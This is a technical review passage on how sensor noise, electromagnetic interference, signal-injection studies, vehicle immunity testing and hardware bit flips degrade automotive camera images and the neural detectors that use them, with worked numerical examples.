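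To measure a sensor's susceptibility, Gilroy covered the lens so that every row should read the same, and added a 1-volt peak-to-peak ripple to the 3.3-volt analogue supply. He raised the ripple's frequency from 50 hertz to 1 megahertz in steps of 1 kilohertz and took three raw images at each step. For each image, a program averaged the pixel values in every row and calculated the standard deviation of those averages, separately for red, green and blue. The row-noise score was the mean of these standard deviations over colours and images. Averaging along a row suppresses random pixel noise but preserves the bands.

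On one automotive sensor, the OmniVision OV10635, the score was 0.4 grey levels out of 255 without added ripple and 27.1 with ripple at 100 kilohertz. The score peaked at 126 kilohertz on this sensor and at 81 kilohertz on a second, the OV7955. An engineer can use a curve of score against ripple frequency to choose a voltage regulator whose ripple avoids the sensitive range. Gilroy places the start of the OV10635's susceptibility at 68 kilohertz, which seems inconsistent with his validation images, where the score had already reached 8.8 at 25 kilohertz.

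The scores overstate what a finished camera would show, because a 1-volt ripple is very large for a 3.3-volt supply and Gilroy turned off the sensor's black-level calibration, which would have removed part of the bands. The calibration uses optically black pixels, which share the supply error of the other pixels. Subtracting each row's black-pixel average removes this error but adds a smaller one from the black pixels' own random noise. With 16 black pixels per row and a read noise of 3 electrons, the added row error is 3 / √16, or 0.75 electrons.

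Gilroy also describes row noise as constant from frame to frame, which is possible only if the ripple is at the same point in its cycle at the start of every frame. At 30 frames per second, a 100-kilohertz ripple completes 3,333⅓ cycles per frame, so the bands should move by a third of their spacing each time. This doesn't affect his measurements, because his score doesn't depend on where the bands lie, but the bands in a simulated video should normally drift. *ELVIS* (2025), which simulates night video, draws its banding from a Gaussian distribution instead. This suits irregular stripes better than the regular pattern of a single ripple frequency.

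### Measuring the parameters

Engineers usually measure the other parameters with the photon transfer method in EMVA's standard. They light the bare sensor evenly and take two images at the same exposure, then repeat this at many brightness levels. Subtracting one image of a pair from the other cancels the fixed pattern. Half the variance of the difference is the variance of the random noise in a single image.

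This variance forms a straight line, the photon transfer curve, when plotted against the average grey value above black. The slope is the gain K, the number of grey levels per electron. If the variance is 257.3 at a grey value of 500 and 1,257.3 at 2,500, the slope is 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5, so each electron adds half a grey level. Extending the line to zero light gives a variance of 7.3. Subtracting the rounding error of about 0.1 and dividing by K² gives 29 squared electrons, the sum of dark charge and squared read noise (20 + 9 in the earlier example). Repeating the dark measurement at several exposure times separates the two, because only dark charge grows with time. With a million pixels, the statistical error of each variance is only about 0.14 per cent.

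EMVA sets no general limit beyond which a pixel is defective, because applications differ too much. Instead, the engineer averages many images to remove random noise, then plots the number of pixels against the size of their deviation. Users can read off how many pixels exceed the limit they have set for themselves.

The method requires a sensor whose output is proportional to the light and whose noise is independent between pixels. EMVA warns that demosaicing, noise reduction and sharpening make the noise dependent between pixels. Skorka, Romanczyk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Signal and Noise Metrics of High Dynamic Range Image Sensors* that automotive sensors often don't have a proportional output, because they mostly run in high-dynamic-range mode.

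In one common design, the sensor merges a long exposure for the dark areas with a short one for the bright areas. Suppose the long exposure lasts 16 times as long as the short one and the pixel fills up at 10,000 electrons. Just below that point, photon noise alone gives an SNR of √10,000 = 100. Just above it, the camera switches to the short exposure, which has collected only 625 electrons, and the SNR drops to 25. A slightly brighter patch of road can therefore be four times as noisy, relative to its signal, as the patch next to it. Lecture slides by the University of Oslo (2020) describe this drop, as well as the false edges that appear around moving objects because the exposures happen at different times. A single straight line cannot describe the noise of such a sensor, and *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation* (Koren, 2026) still lists the modelling of these sensors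 as unfinished work.

In March 2025, IEEE (2025) published IEEE 2020-2024, an image-quality standard for the car industry. Imatest, a test-equipment company that helped to write the standard, lists noise among its seven performance indicators on the page *IEEE 2020-2024 standard*. Skorka and Romanczyk (2022) explain in *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* that the noise part mostly builds on existing camera standards but adapts the tests to fisheye lenses, high-dynamic-range data, near-infrared light and a wider range of temperatures. The wider temperature range is especially useful because dark charge depends strongly on heat.

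### Adding noise before or after the ISP

Many robustness tests simply add Gaussian noise of the same strength to every pixel of a finished 8-bit image. Real noise differs in two ways.

Noise in the finished picture depends on brightness, but gamma correction makes the relationship less simple than the equation implies. If 10,000 electrons correspond to a finished value of 255 and the gamma curve has an exponent of 1/2.2, the noise is roughly the pixel's finished value divided by 2.2 times its SNR. For the hot sensor in the table, this gives 1.3 grey levels at 10,000 electrons, 1.7 at 1,000 and 3.9 at 100. Uniform noise is therefore a tolerable approximation for the brighter parts of this picture, but noise set to match them would be only a third as strong as it should be on the pedestrian's coat.

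Real noise is also correlated between neighbouring pixels. When demosaicing fills in a missing green value by averaging four green neighbours, the result has half their noise and a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. Noise reduction then smooths the grain into larger blotches and can remove real detail, particularly in dark areas (*ILLRAW*, 2026). A detector's early layers combine neighbouring pixels, which cancels independent noise better than correlated noise. Averaging nine pixels divides the noise by 3 if it is independent, but by only 1.3 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Independent noise added after the ISP may therefore degrade a detector's performance less than real noise of the same strength.

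*Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) shows that, conversely, models of raw noise don't fit finished pictures. The consistent procedure is to add noise to raw data and then run the camera's ISP. *SNIC* (2025) calibrates its noise model on real cameras and uses recorded dark frames when a Gaussian doesn't fit a sensor's read noise. *SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark for spatial reasoning, instead reverses the gamma curve of a finished picture, adds photon and read noise, and encodes the picture again. This makes the noise depend on brightness, but demosaicing can't correlate the noise because the picture is already in full colour.

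Scaling down a bright raw image to simulate a dark scene leaves too little photon noise. Suppose a pixel has 1,000 electrons and a photon-noise variance of 1,000. Dividing its value by ten gives 100 electrons but a variance of only 10. A real pixel with 100 electrons has a variance of 100, so the simulation must add noise with a variance of 90. *Rawgment* (2022) applies this kind of correction when preparing training images for recognition networks.

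The effect of this choice on detectors is less clear. *Rawgment* and several other studies are relevant, but they change the training data or the input format rather than only the point at which the noise enters. In *Raw or Cooked?* (2023), a detector that read raw data through a learned brightness adjustment found objects in poor light that a detector using finished images missed. Raw data without the adjustment gave poor results. *SimROD* (2025) ran a detector on single colour channels of dark raw images. The detector scored about 10 AP points higher on green, which had the highest SNR, than on red, and about 20 points higher than on blue. Noise probably explains part of that gap, but the Bayer pattern also has twice as many green pixels as red or blue, so the green channel records finer detail.

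Other findings suggest that the effect may be small in ordinary light. *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) cites 2017 work by Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson suggesting that raw noise may hardly affect recognition tasks. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) estimated the noise in real images at less than half a grey level after processing and downsizing, and left noise out of its baseline simulation. Neither finding rules out a large effect at night on a hot sensor, where the equation predicts the most noise.

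A direct test would take two copies of the same raw images, add equally strong noise before the ISP in one and after it in the other, then run the same detector on both. The results would apply mainly to the sensor that took the images. *RAWild* (2026), which trains detectors on raw data from several sensors, notes that hardware differences make raw images of the same scene differ much more than processed ones.

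## How electromagnetic interference damages an image

Electromagnetic interference (EMI) appears and disappears with its source, unlike sensor noise. It can enter through any conductor between the photodiodes and the image signal processor (ISP). Its effect on the image depends mostly on whether it enters before or after the sensor digitizes its voltages.

### How interference gets into the wiring

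A wire and its return path form a loop, and a changing magnetic field inside the loop induces a voltage. The voltage equals the area of the loop times the rate at which the field changes, so a long cable with widely spaced conductors picks up more than a short trace on a circuit board close to its ground layer. A changing electric field also moves charge on the wire. Both effects make the wiring act as an unintended antenna. Interference can also reach the camera by conduction along a wire it shares with other equipment, as when an unsteady power supply causes row noise.

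A car is exposed to many sources of electromagnetic interference. The inverter of an electric car switches hundreds of volts on and off thousands of times a second to drive the motor, and voltage converters do the same on a smaller scale. Brushed motors, common in wipers and window lifts, make small sparks as they turn. Phones and two-way radios transmit from inside the cabin, and broadcast masts transmit from outside it. A passenger who slides across a seat and then touches metal can cause an electrostatic discharge, a spark whose current rises in about a nanosecond. *Classification of electromagnetic interference induced image noise in an analog video link* (Purcell and Eising, 2022) links the electrification of vehicles with stricter immunity requirements for their electronics.

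A CSI-2 camera link is designed to tolerate some interference. It normally sends its bits over pairs of wires, and the receiver responds only to the difference between the two voltages. Suppose a 1 means 300 millivolts on the first wire and 100 on the second, a difference of +200 millivolts, and a 0 means the reverse. Interference that adds 500 millivolts to both wires leaves the difference unchanged, so the receiver still reads a 1. But no real pair is perfectly symmetrical. If the second wire picks up 5 per cent more interference than the first, then interference that adds 5 volts to the first wire adds 5.25 volts to the second. The difference drops to −50 millivolts, and the receiver reads a 0 instead of a 1.

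Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) observed this imbalance in *GlitchHiker*, a study of signal injection, which is EMI produced on purpose to change a sensor's output. They used a small camera module attached to a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. The two wires of a pair carried different amounts of interference, so some remained in the difference between their signals. The team then exposed three points of the system one at a time, shielding the other two. The interference damaged the image only when it reached the cable.

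Electrostatic discharges at the cable produced similar damage, so the effect doesn't depend on a specially designed signal. Owners of phones, webcams and Raspberry Pi cameras had been posting pictures with similar purple stripes for years. Jiang and colleagues suspect EMI caused those stripes too, but nobody measured it at the time.

Vehicle cameras often use a coaxial cable, whose outer conductor shields the inner one. How much interference gets in depends largely on the shield and its connections, so measurements on the flat cable of a camera module don't apply directly to coaxial cables.

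### Lost lines and false colours

A few wrong bits would ordinarily spoil a few pixels. On the Raspberry Pi they can miscolour most of a frame, because of what the receiver does after it finds the error:

1. The sensor sends each image line as a packet, with extra bits that let the receiver check it.
2. Interference changes some of the bits, and the check fails.
3. The receiver discards the line and sets an error flag. It does not advance its write pointer, which marks the place in memory for the next line.
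4. The next good line goes into the place of the missing one, and every later line ends up one place too high.
5. The ISP processes the frame as if it were complete, and assigns colours by position.

Jiang and colleagues worked out from the camera driver's source code that the chip discards bad lines, and the engineers who wrote the driver confirmed it. File sizes support this finding. A raw frame of 480 lines normally took up 384,000 bytes, or 800 per line, but one recorded during interference had only 380,928, a shortfall of 3.84 lines. A receiver that drops whole lines can't lose a fraction of one, so the recording software probably rounded the file to complete blocks of data.

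The colour change follows from the Bayer pattern. Take a uniform patch, a dull green with raw values of red 80, green 120 and blue 60, and suppose that row 2 goes missing:

| Place in memory | Row stored there | Raw values | Filters the ISP assumes | Colours it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80, 120, 80, 120 | R, G, R, G | Red 80, green 120 |
| 2 | 3 | 80, 120, 80, 120 | G, B, G, B | Green 80, blue 120 |
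| 3 | 4 | 120, 60, 120, 60 | R, G, R, G | Red 120, green 60 |
| 4 | 5 | 80, 120, 80, 120 | G, B, G, B | Green 80, blue 120 |

From the second place down, the ISP reads both red and blue as 120. Its green values alternate between 80 and 60. Demosaicing blends these to about 70, and the dull green patch turns purple.

In general, the new red and blue values both equal the old green, and the new green is the average of the old red and blue. A red traffic light with red, green and blue values of 200, 40 and 40 would become 40, 120 and 40, which is green. Jiang and colleagues show the same effect on a colour chart, where the red area turns green and the green area turns purple.

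A grey patch with raw values of 100 in all three colours keeps those values after a lost line, and the grey squares on the chart did not change. However, a real sensor usually records more green than red or blue from a grey surface, and white balance corrects the difference only after demosaicing. Suppose grey asphalt has raw red, green and blue values of 50, 100 and 50, and white balance doubles red and blue to give an even 100. After a lost line, the ISP reads 100, 50 and 100, and the same doubling produces 200, 50 and 200, a strong magenta. Jiang and colleagues attribute the purple colour of most of these stripes to the usual excess of green.

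The false colour continues down the frame until the receiver discards another line. If it discards lines 200 and 500 of a 1,000-line frame, the colours are wrong from place 200 to place 498, almost 30 per cent of the picture. Below that, every line is two places too high, so the filters match again and the colours are correct. The picture therefore has a stripe of false colour with sharp upper and lower edges.

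When a disturbance destroys an even number of neighbouring lines, the rest of the picture moves up but keeps its correct colours, whereas losing an odd number miscolours everything below them. The shift can still affect software that estimates distance from the point where an object meets the road. With a camera 1.3 metres above a flat road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the base of a car 26 metres ahead appears 1,000 × 1.3 / 26 = 50 rows below the horizon. If the receiver drops ten lines between the horizon and the car, the base appears only 40 rows below the horizon, and the software estimates the car's distance as 32.5 metres.

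### Lines from another frame

The damaged pictures were always full size, even with lines missing, because the Raspberry Pi does not clear its memory before it stores a new frame. If 40 of 1,000 lines go missing, the new frame fills places 1 to 960, and places 961 to 1,000 still hold lines from an earlier frame. When the end-of-frame signal arrives, the receiver marks the whole block as complete and passes it to the ISP. A program that checks only the picture's dimensions will not detect the missing lines.

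Jiang and colleagues call this "content stitching". If the 40 lines went missing near the top, the bottom strip of the scene appears twice, once from the new frame, 40 lines too high, and again from the old frame in its proper place. The join is hard to see when few lines are missing, but when many are, it can cut an object in two or repeat part of it.

Interference can also destroy the short packets that mark the start and end of a frame. If an end marker is lost, the receiver keeps writing until the next end marker arrives, and lines from the following frame end up in the same image. If a start marker is lost, the receiver may not write the frame to memory at all. A missing frame would be easier to detect in a log of frame times than in the images.

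Jiang and colleagues produced both stripes and stitched frames in all eight cameras they tried, including two dashboard cameras and three other sealed products. None of the eight was a driver-assistance camera from a car manufacturer. They used code to explain the mechanism only for the Raspberry Pi, and other receivers may handle lost lines differently. A receiver that skipped a bad line's place in the image, instead of giving it to the next line, would keep later lines in position and limit the damage to that line.

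### Interference before the error check

The packet check can only show whether the received values match those the sensor sent. If interference changes a pixel's voltage before the sensor converts it to a number, the wrong value is already in the packet when the sensor calculates the check bits. The packet then passes the check, and the receiver keeps it with no error flag.

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on detecting signal injection, trace noisy dots in the picture to altered pixel values. They first noticed the dots in dark parts of their test pictures, as bright or coloured spots that matched nothing in the scene. Such spots would be much harder to tell from real detail in bright or finely textured areas, so the detection method uses the sensor's covered black pixels.

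Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a more regular pattern in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*. They pointed a Raspberry Pi camera at a screen showing street scenes, and certain interference added semi-transparent bands of red, green and blue to the pictures. No packets went missing. The spacing of the bands changed with the interfering signal, which suggests that the signal interacts with the sensor's row-by-row readout, much as supply ripple does.

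The team considers it "highly likely" that the interference acts on the pixels directly, but leaves the exact cause to future work. The Bayer pattern may explain the colours, because a disturbance that raised the pixel values in only every second row would tint the picture. If the disturbance drifted out of step with the rows, the tint would change down the image.

CCDs are easier to influence at this stage than CMOS sensors. A CCD typically moves the charge of all its pixels through a single output, one pixel after another, and interference can change the voltage of each in turn. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier CCD experiments controlled individual pixels to add arbitrary patterns to an image. The CMOS sensors in most vehicle cameras read a row's pixels together, which makes a chosen pattern much harder to produce, so the CCD results are weak evidence of how interference would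 affect a car's camera images.

A tester can detect lost lines from error flags and irregular frame lengths, provided that the software records them. Interference with the analogue values shows up only in the pixel values.

### How vehicles and cameras are tested for immunity

In the many countries that apply *Regulation No 10* (2012), a set of electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), cars and their electronics must pass immunity tests before they go on sale. The regulation, which UNECE has amended several times since 2012, defines immunity as the ability to operate "without degradation of performance" in the presence of specified disturbances, including radio transmitters inside and outside the vehicle. Manufacturers must also state which transmitters an owner may install and provide evidence that these will not impair the vehicle.

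Whole vehicles undergo tests with radiated disturbances, and components with both radiated and conducted ones. A manufacturer can have the complete vehicle tested, or show that all its relevant components already have approval and that it installed them as their approvals require. The test methods come largely from international standards:

| Standard | Disturbance | Test object |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 11451 | Radio-frequency fields | Whole vehicle |
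| ISO 11452 | Radio-frequency fields, or currents induced in the cable harness | Component |
| ISO 7637 | Short voltage pulses on supply wires, or coupled into signal wires | Component |
| ISO 10605 | Electrostatic discharge | Component or whole vehicle |

The annexes to the 2012 regulation do not cover electrostatic discharge, so a test under ISO 10605 generally depends on the manufacturer's specification. The current series of amendments took effect on 17 June 2025, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *Key Changes in ECE R.10 Revision 007* (2025). These amendments add a method from ISO 11452-11 that uses a reverberation chamber, a metal room in which reflections expose the component to fields from many directions.

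The regulation sets no minimum image quality for cameras. Before the test, the technical service and the manufacturer write a plan that states how the equipment will operate, which functions they will monitor, and what counts as a failure. UNECE's 2016 revision kept this arrangement. The ISO methods help define failure by grading how a function behaves. BSI's *Vehicle test methods for electrical disturbances from narrowband radiated electromagnetic energy*, the British edition of a whole-vehicle standard, refers to guidelines for this "function performance status classification". Broadly, a function may work normally throughout, deviate and then recover by itself, recover only after a restart, or need more extensive intervention.

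A camera may deliver ten striped frames and then return to normal by itself. For a reversing camera that only feeds a screen, the test plan may accept this, because the driver sees a flicker that lasts a third of a second. For automatic emergency braking, the same ten frames might delay the detection of a pedestrian. Two cameras can therefore pass nominally the same test with very different levels of image damage, so anyone who relies on a pass needs to see the test plan.

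The 2012 regulation lists brakes and steering among its immunity-related functions but, unlike more recent amendments, does not mention the sensors of an automated driving system (ADS). In November 2025, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, added missing ADS failure criteria for a test with the brakes applied, according to *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 07 series of amendments* (2025) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 3 to the 07 series of amendments* (2026) records that the forum adopted a further supplement in June 2026, with a test condition called "Active ADS Mode" and matching failure criteria. An April 2026 draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement to the 07 series of amendments* (2026), extended the immunity-related functions to the performance of ADS sensors.

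The proposals require the driving system to operate during the test. If it can't function in the laboratory, the manufacturer may use another method with the approval authority's agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Camera-based systems may well need this exception, since a test chamber has no road or traffic for the camera to film.

### Grading the video

When a test plan calls for monitoring the picture, a technician usually watches it on a screen outside the chamber, and two technicians may disagree about how much noise is too much. Purcell and Eising tried to make this judgement more consistent with a neural network. Their images came from a real immunity test of an analogue camera link under ISO 11452-4, in which a clamp around the cable harness induces a controlled current. An optical link carried the video out of the chamber so that it would pick up no further interference.

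They had a reason not to use the standard measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It compares a frame with a clean reference:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE) decibels

MSE is the mean of the squared differences between the pixel values of an image and those of its reference. If every pixel is off by 2 grey levels, the MSE is 4 and a viewer will notice nothing. If 1 per cent of the pixels are off by 20 and form a line, the MSE is also 4, but the line may be plainly visible. The PSNR is 42.1 decibels in both cases. An analogue link also never delivers the same values twice, so the image always differs somewhat from the reference.

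Purcell and Eising sorted frames by eye into five levels: no visible noise, low, medium, high, and a failed link, which turns the screen plain blue. For each level they used 800 images for training, 200 for validation and 100 for the final test. They shrank the frames to 227 by 227 pixels, converted them to grey and trained four networks. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, graded 87 per cent of the test images correctly. The smallest network, with about 138,000 parameters, graded 99 per cent correctly.

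These totals include two easy levels, clean pictures and blue screens, which every network graded perfectly. On the other three, AlexNet graded 78 per cent of the images correctly and the smallest network 98 per cent. The published precision and recall figures imply that AlexNet graded 56 of the 100 high-noise images as medium, and underrating noise is the worse kind of error for a safety test. Regularisation, a training method that penalises large weights, raised AlexNet's overall accuracy to 96 per cent but lowered the smallest network's to 94. The networks learned one team's visual grading, with boundaries that Purcell and Eising themselves call arbitrary. The test images came from the same link and the same kind of pattern as the training images, so accuracy on another camera could be lower.

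The link carried a still pattern of colour bars instead of a camera picture, because a test chamber is usually too dark for a useful one. Any change in a still pattern must come from interference, and the bars cover a wide range of colours. But the test can't detect interference that acts on the image sensor's own voltages, because the sensor isn't supplying the picture. On a digital link, plain vertical bars would also hide the loss of ten lines, or their replacement with lines from the previous frame, because all the rows are alike and every frame is the same. A moving pattern with numbered rows could reveal these line faults.

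Visible noise is also an indirect criterion for a camera that supplies images to a detector. The detector's output might change because of a faint pattern that a technician accepts, or stay the same despite an obvious one.

### Passing the tests and resisting deliberate interference

Researchers who study signal injection doubt that immunity tests offer much protection against it. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on detection, call EMC standards a core defence against unintentional interference but "not sufficient" against deliberate interference. They cite earlier studies as evidence that compliant systems remain vulnerable despite shielding, filtering and grounding. Jiang and colleagues found the shielding in commercial cameras less effective than they expected.

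There is a reasonable case for the tests. A field induces the same voltage in a wire whether it is accidental or deliberate, so a camera that tolerates a strong field in the chamber should tolerate an equal or weaker field of the same kind on the road. Most of the vulnerable cameras in these studies were development boards or consumer products, and consumer electronics generally face weaker immunity tests than vehicle components do. The Raspberry Pi experiments used a camera module without a vehicle housing or cable. These studies therefore do not establish that a camera approved for a car would fail in the same way.

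An immunity test can apply only a sample of the possible disturbances, and UNECE's definition of immunity covers only "specified" ones. An attacker can look for a signal to which one camera model is unusually sensitive, and can bring the source very close. Jiang and colleagues worked within about 30 centimetres of the cameras, which would be difficult on a moving car but possible on one that is parked or in a workshop. Passing the test is good evidence that the monitored functions resist the disturbances in the test plan, but much weaker evidence that they resist a signal chosen to exploit the camera.

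A test can miss even ordinary interference if it damages only a few frames. Suppose a field spoils one frame in 200, and the laboratory applies it for two seconds while the camera records 30 frames per second. The chance that any of the 60 frames shows damage is 1 − (199/200)⁶⁰, or about 26 per cent, and the technician would still have to notice a single bad frame. Applying the field for 20 seconds would raise the chance to 95 per cent but take ten times as long in the chamber. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working group on EMC was still discussing a minimum duration in September 2026, along with immunity tests for blind-spot detection and active driving systems.

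## Transient faults in the data path and the processor

Interference on the wiring causes some brief errors, and the chips that store, move and process the image cause others when they occasionally lose data or miscalculate. Some chip faults change the image, for example by flipping a bit in one pixel or delivering an old frame. Others leave the image intact but corrupt the neural network's calculations. Engineers can find a wrong pixel by inspecting the saved camera image, but they can't detect an error in the network this way.

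### Causes and duration

The neutrons that Theuwissen blamed for hot pixels also pass through memory chips and processors. When one hits a silicon nucleus, it releases a burst of charge that can turn a stored 0 into a 1 without damaging the chip, which is called a soft error. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) names voltage violations as another cause. If the supply voltage dips, transistors switch more slowly, and a result may not be ready when the next circuit reads it. In a chip with marginal timing, heat or ageing alone can cause the same error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that identifies marginal timing as the major source of undetected errors in ordinary processors. On the camera cable, noise or a poor contact can change bits in transit, as in the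 lines lost to electromagnetic interference.

How long a flipped bit affects the detector depends on which memory holds it. A flipped pixel lasts only until the next frame overwrites it. The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally load once at start-up, so a flipped weight affects every frame until the software reloads it. Both faults are transient because the hardware is undamaged. Wan and colleagues simulated short-lived and persistent flips in a simple navigation task. A register flip that affected a single decision had a negligible effect compared with a memory flip that lasted for the whole run.

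The image sensor also has registers, which hold settings such as the exposure time. If a fault clears the bit worth 256 in an exposure setting of 500 row times, the setting falls to 244 and the picture is about half as bright. Automatic exposure would probably write a new value within a few frames. A setting that the software writes only at start-up, such as the readout mode, would stay wrong until a restart.

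### The size of a single flip

In an 8-bit pixel, the top bit is worth 128 brightness levels and the lowest bit is worth one. The range is far wider in the 32-bit floating-point numbers that many networks use. These have a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and their value is normally

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the number by only 2⁻²⁴.

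| Stored value | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit pixel, 100 | Lowest | 101 |
| 8-bit pixel, 100 | Top | 228 |
| 32-bit floating point, 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.5 + 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32-bit floating point, 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit floating point, 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer weight, 0.5 | Top | −0.5 |

The result also depends on the bit's original value. Flipping the top exponent bit from 1 to 0 turns 2 into 0, while flipping it from 0 to 1 turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into "not a number" (NaN), a code for an undefined result. Convolution then spreads the error, because a layer with 3×3 filters and 64 output channels uses each input value to compute up to 576 output values.

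Many embedded processors run networks in 8-bit integers to save time and energy. Each integer is multiplied by a scale factor to give the value it represents. With a scale factor of 1/128, the integer 64 represents 0.5, and flipping its top bit gives −64, or −0.5. That is a serious error for one weight, but a single bit flip can't change a value by more than half the range. The processor usually adds up the products as 32-bit integers, in which flipping a high bit can change the sum by more than a billion, but converting the sum back to 8 bits normally clips it to the 8-bit range. A bit flip in the scale factor can do more damage, because the scale factor is often a floating-point number that a whole channel or layer shares.

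### Old pictures and missing ones

A late or repeated frame can mislead the detector even if every bit in it is correct. In a freeze, the software receives the same frame repeatedly. At 30 frames per second, ten stale frames last a third of a second, during which a car moving at 100 kilometres per hour travels 9.3 metres.

The detector finds the same objects in a frozen picture with the same confidence as before, so its output looks normal. But software that estimates closing speed from the growth of the boxes will get it wrong. If a stationary car is 50 metres ahead when the picture freezes, its box should grow by 23 per cent over those 9.3 metres, but it stays the same size, which implies a closing speed of zero. A dropped frame is easier to handle if the software detects it, because a tracker can estimate where the objects are until the next frame arrives.

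### What the checks catch

Three common protections cover different parts of the path:

- A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from the data and the receiver calculates again. It catches most changes in transit. A 16-bit checksum lets through about one in 65,536 randomly scrambled packets. It can't detect a value that was wrong before the sender calculated it, and a stale frame has a perfectly valid checksum.
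- Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with each word of data, commonly 8 for every 64. The usual scheme corrects one flipped bit per word and reports two. It protects only stored data. If a multiplier outputs 7 for 2 × 3, the memory will store the 7 with correct check bits.
- A frame counter gives each picture a number. A repeated number indicates a freeze and a gap indicates a loss, while a late frame also needs a time stamp. The number should come from the sensor, because software that numbers frames on arrival can put a new number on an old picture.

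Monitors that examine the picture itself can supplement these checks.

Tung and colleagues classify the outcomes of hardware faults into four categories from the Open Compute Project, an industry group. A benign fault leaves the program's output unchanged. A corrected fault is one that the protection repairs. In a detected unrecoverable error, the hardware reports a problem that it can't repair. Silent data corruption is a wrong result that the hardware doesn't report. Even a detected error can affect the car, because a processor that stops and restarts produces no object detections in the meantime.

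### Measuring failure rates in a neutron beam

Soft errors are so rare that one processor might take years to produce a useful number of them. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022) therefore put two Nvidia data-centre GPUs into neutron beams in Britain and the United States. The GPUs ran several networks, including the object detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour over the same area at sea level, so one hour in the beam corresponds to about 970 million hours of normal operation.

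Engineers express such results in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours:

FIT = errors ÷ neutrons per cm² × 13 × 10⁹

For example, ten errors in an hour of beam time that delivers 1.26 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre would give 10.3 FIT. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would then have about four failures a year.

The team called an error critical if it changed what the network detected, and tolerable if it changed only the underlying numbers. Up to 61 per cent of the errors were critical, depending on the configuration. ECC reduced the overall error rate by about a factor of ten, but it did not reduce the critical errors from unprotected parts of the GPU. One such part is the scheduler, which controls threads in groups of 32, so a single upset can corrupt 32 results.

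Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then tried to reproduce these errors with fault injection, in which software changes a value while the network runs. YOLOv3's misdetection rate in the beam was 8.66 times the rate with single-bit flips. When they replaced results with random numbers or zeros, including all 32 results in a group, the rate came very close to the beam's. They injected faults only on pictures for which the beam had already caused critical errors. This probably raised the injected rates, so single-bit flips may understate the misdetection rate even more, and the close match of the other fault models is weaker evidence than it seems.

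Tung and colleagues simulated the logic gates of a data-centre GPU to see what wrong values faults produce. In each run they held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 while the GPU performed a basic operation such as matrix multiplication. Only 1 per cent of about 600 million corrupted values were infinite or NaN, so software that checks for these would miss almost all of the errors. Zeros made up 51 per cent, and the other 48 per cent were ordinary-looking numbers, fewer than 40 per cent of which differed from the correct value by a single bit. The exponent bits flipped least often.

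These were permanent faults, and Tung and colleagues accept that bit flips in memory can represent transient faults. The beam results suggest that this model is too simple for a GPU. The share of zeros may also be specific to the test, because the output memory held zeros before each run and a fault that blocked a calculation left them there. In a program that reuses its memory without clearing it, the same fault might leave values from the previous frame.

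### Limiting the values in a network

Checking a network by running it twice would take too long in many cars. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, cite a limit of 33 milliseconds per frame and 25.5 milliseconds for one pass of the detector YOLOv5, so two passes would take 51 milliseconds. Their early remedy, Ranger, corrects errors within a single pass. It records the largest values that occur in the network on a sample of the training data, then reduces any larger value to the recorded maximum.

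The position of the limits affects how much of an error they remove. Suppose a layer's output never exceeds 10 in normal use, and a bit flip in the pooling step after it changes a 2 to 1,026. If the next limit in the network is 1,000, it reduces the value only to 1,000. Ranger also applies the earlier limit to the pooling step, which reduces the value to 10. The network can usually tolerate an error of that size.

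To test this, Chen and colleagues flipped one random bit in the result of a random operation, 3,000 or 5,000 times per network. With Ranger, the share of flips that changed the answer fell from 14.92 to 0.44 per cent in six image classifiers. In two networks that choose a steering angle, it fell from 24.98 to 0.49 per cent and from 20.42 to 7.35 per cent. (The paper's combined figures for the two, 23.76 and 2.49 per cent, don't match the averages of these numbers.) Ranger added 0.53 per cent more arithmetic and raised the measured running time by 2.4 per cent, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. The tests used fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, so avoiding floating-point arithmetic does not by itself prevent silent errors.

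Ranger's success rates depend on favourable assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that ECC or similar checks protected the memory. They also ignored faults in control logic because it occupies little of the chip, but in the later GPU studies control logic was a source of large errors. An upper limit also has no effect on a value that has wrongly become zero, which was the most common corruption in the gate-level simulation.

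*Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method on larger errors in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. Its fault model comes from *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022), which draws on beam experiments and circuit simulations to describe how one transient fault corrupts many elements of a convolution's output. To simulate these faults, the team multiplied rows, columns or blocks of values in random layers by a random number.

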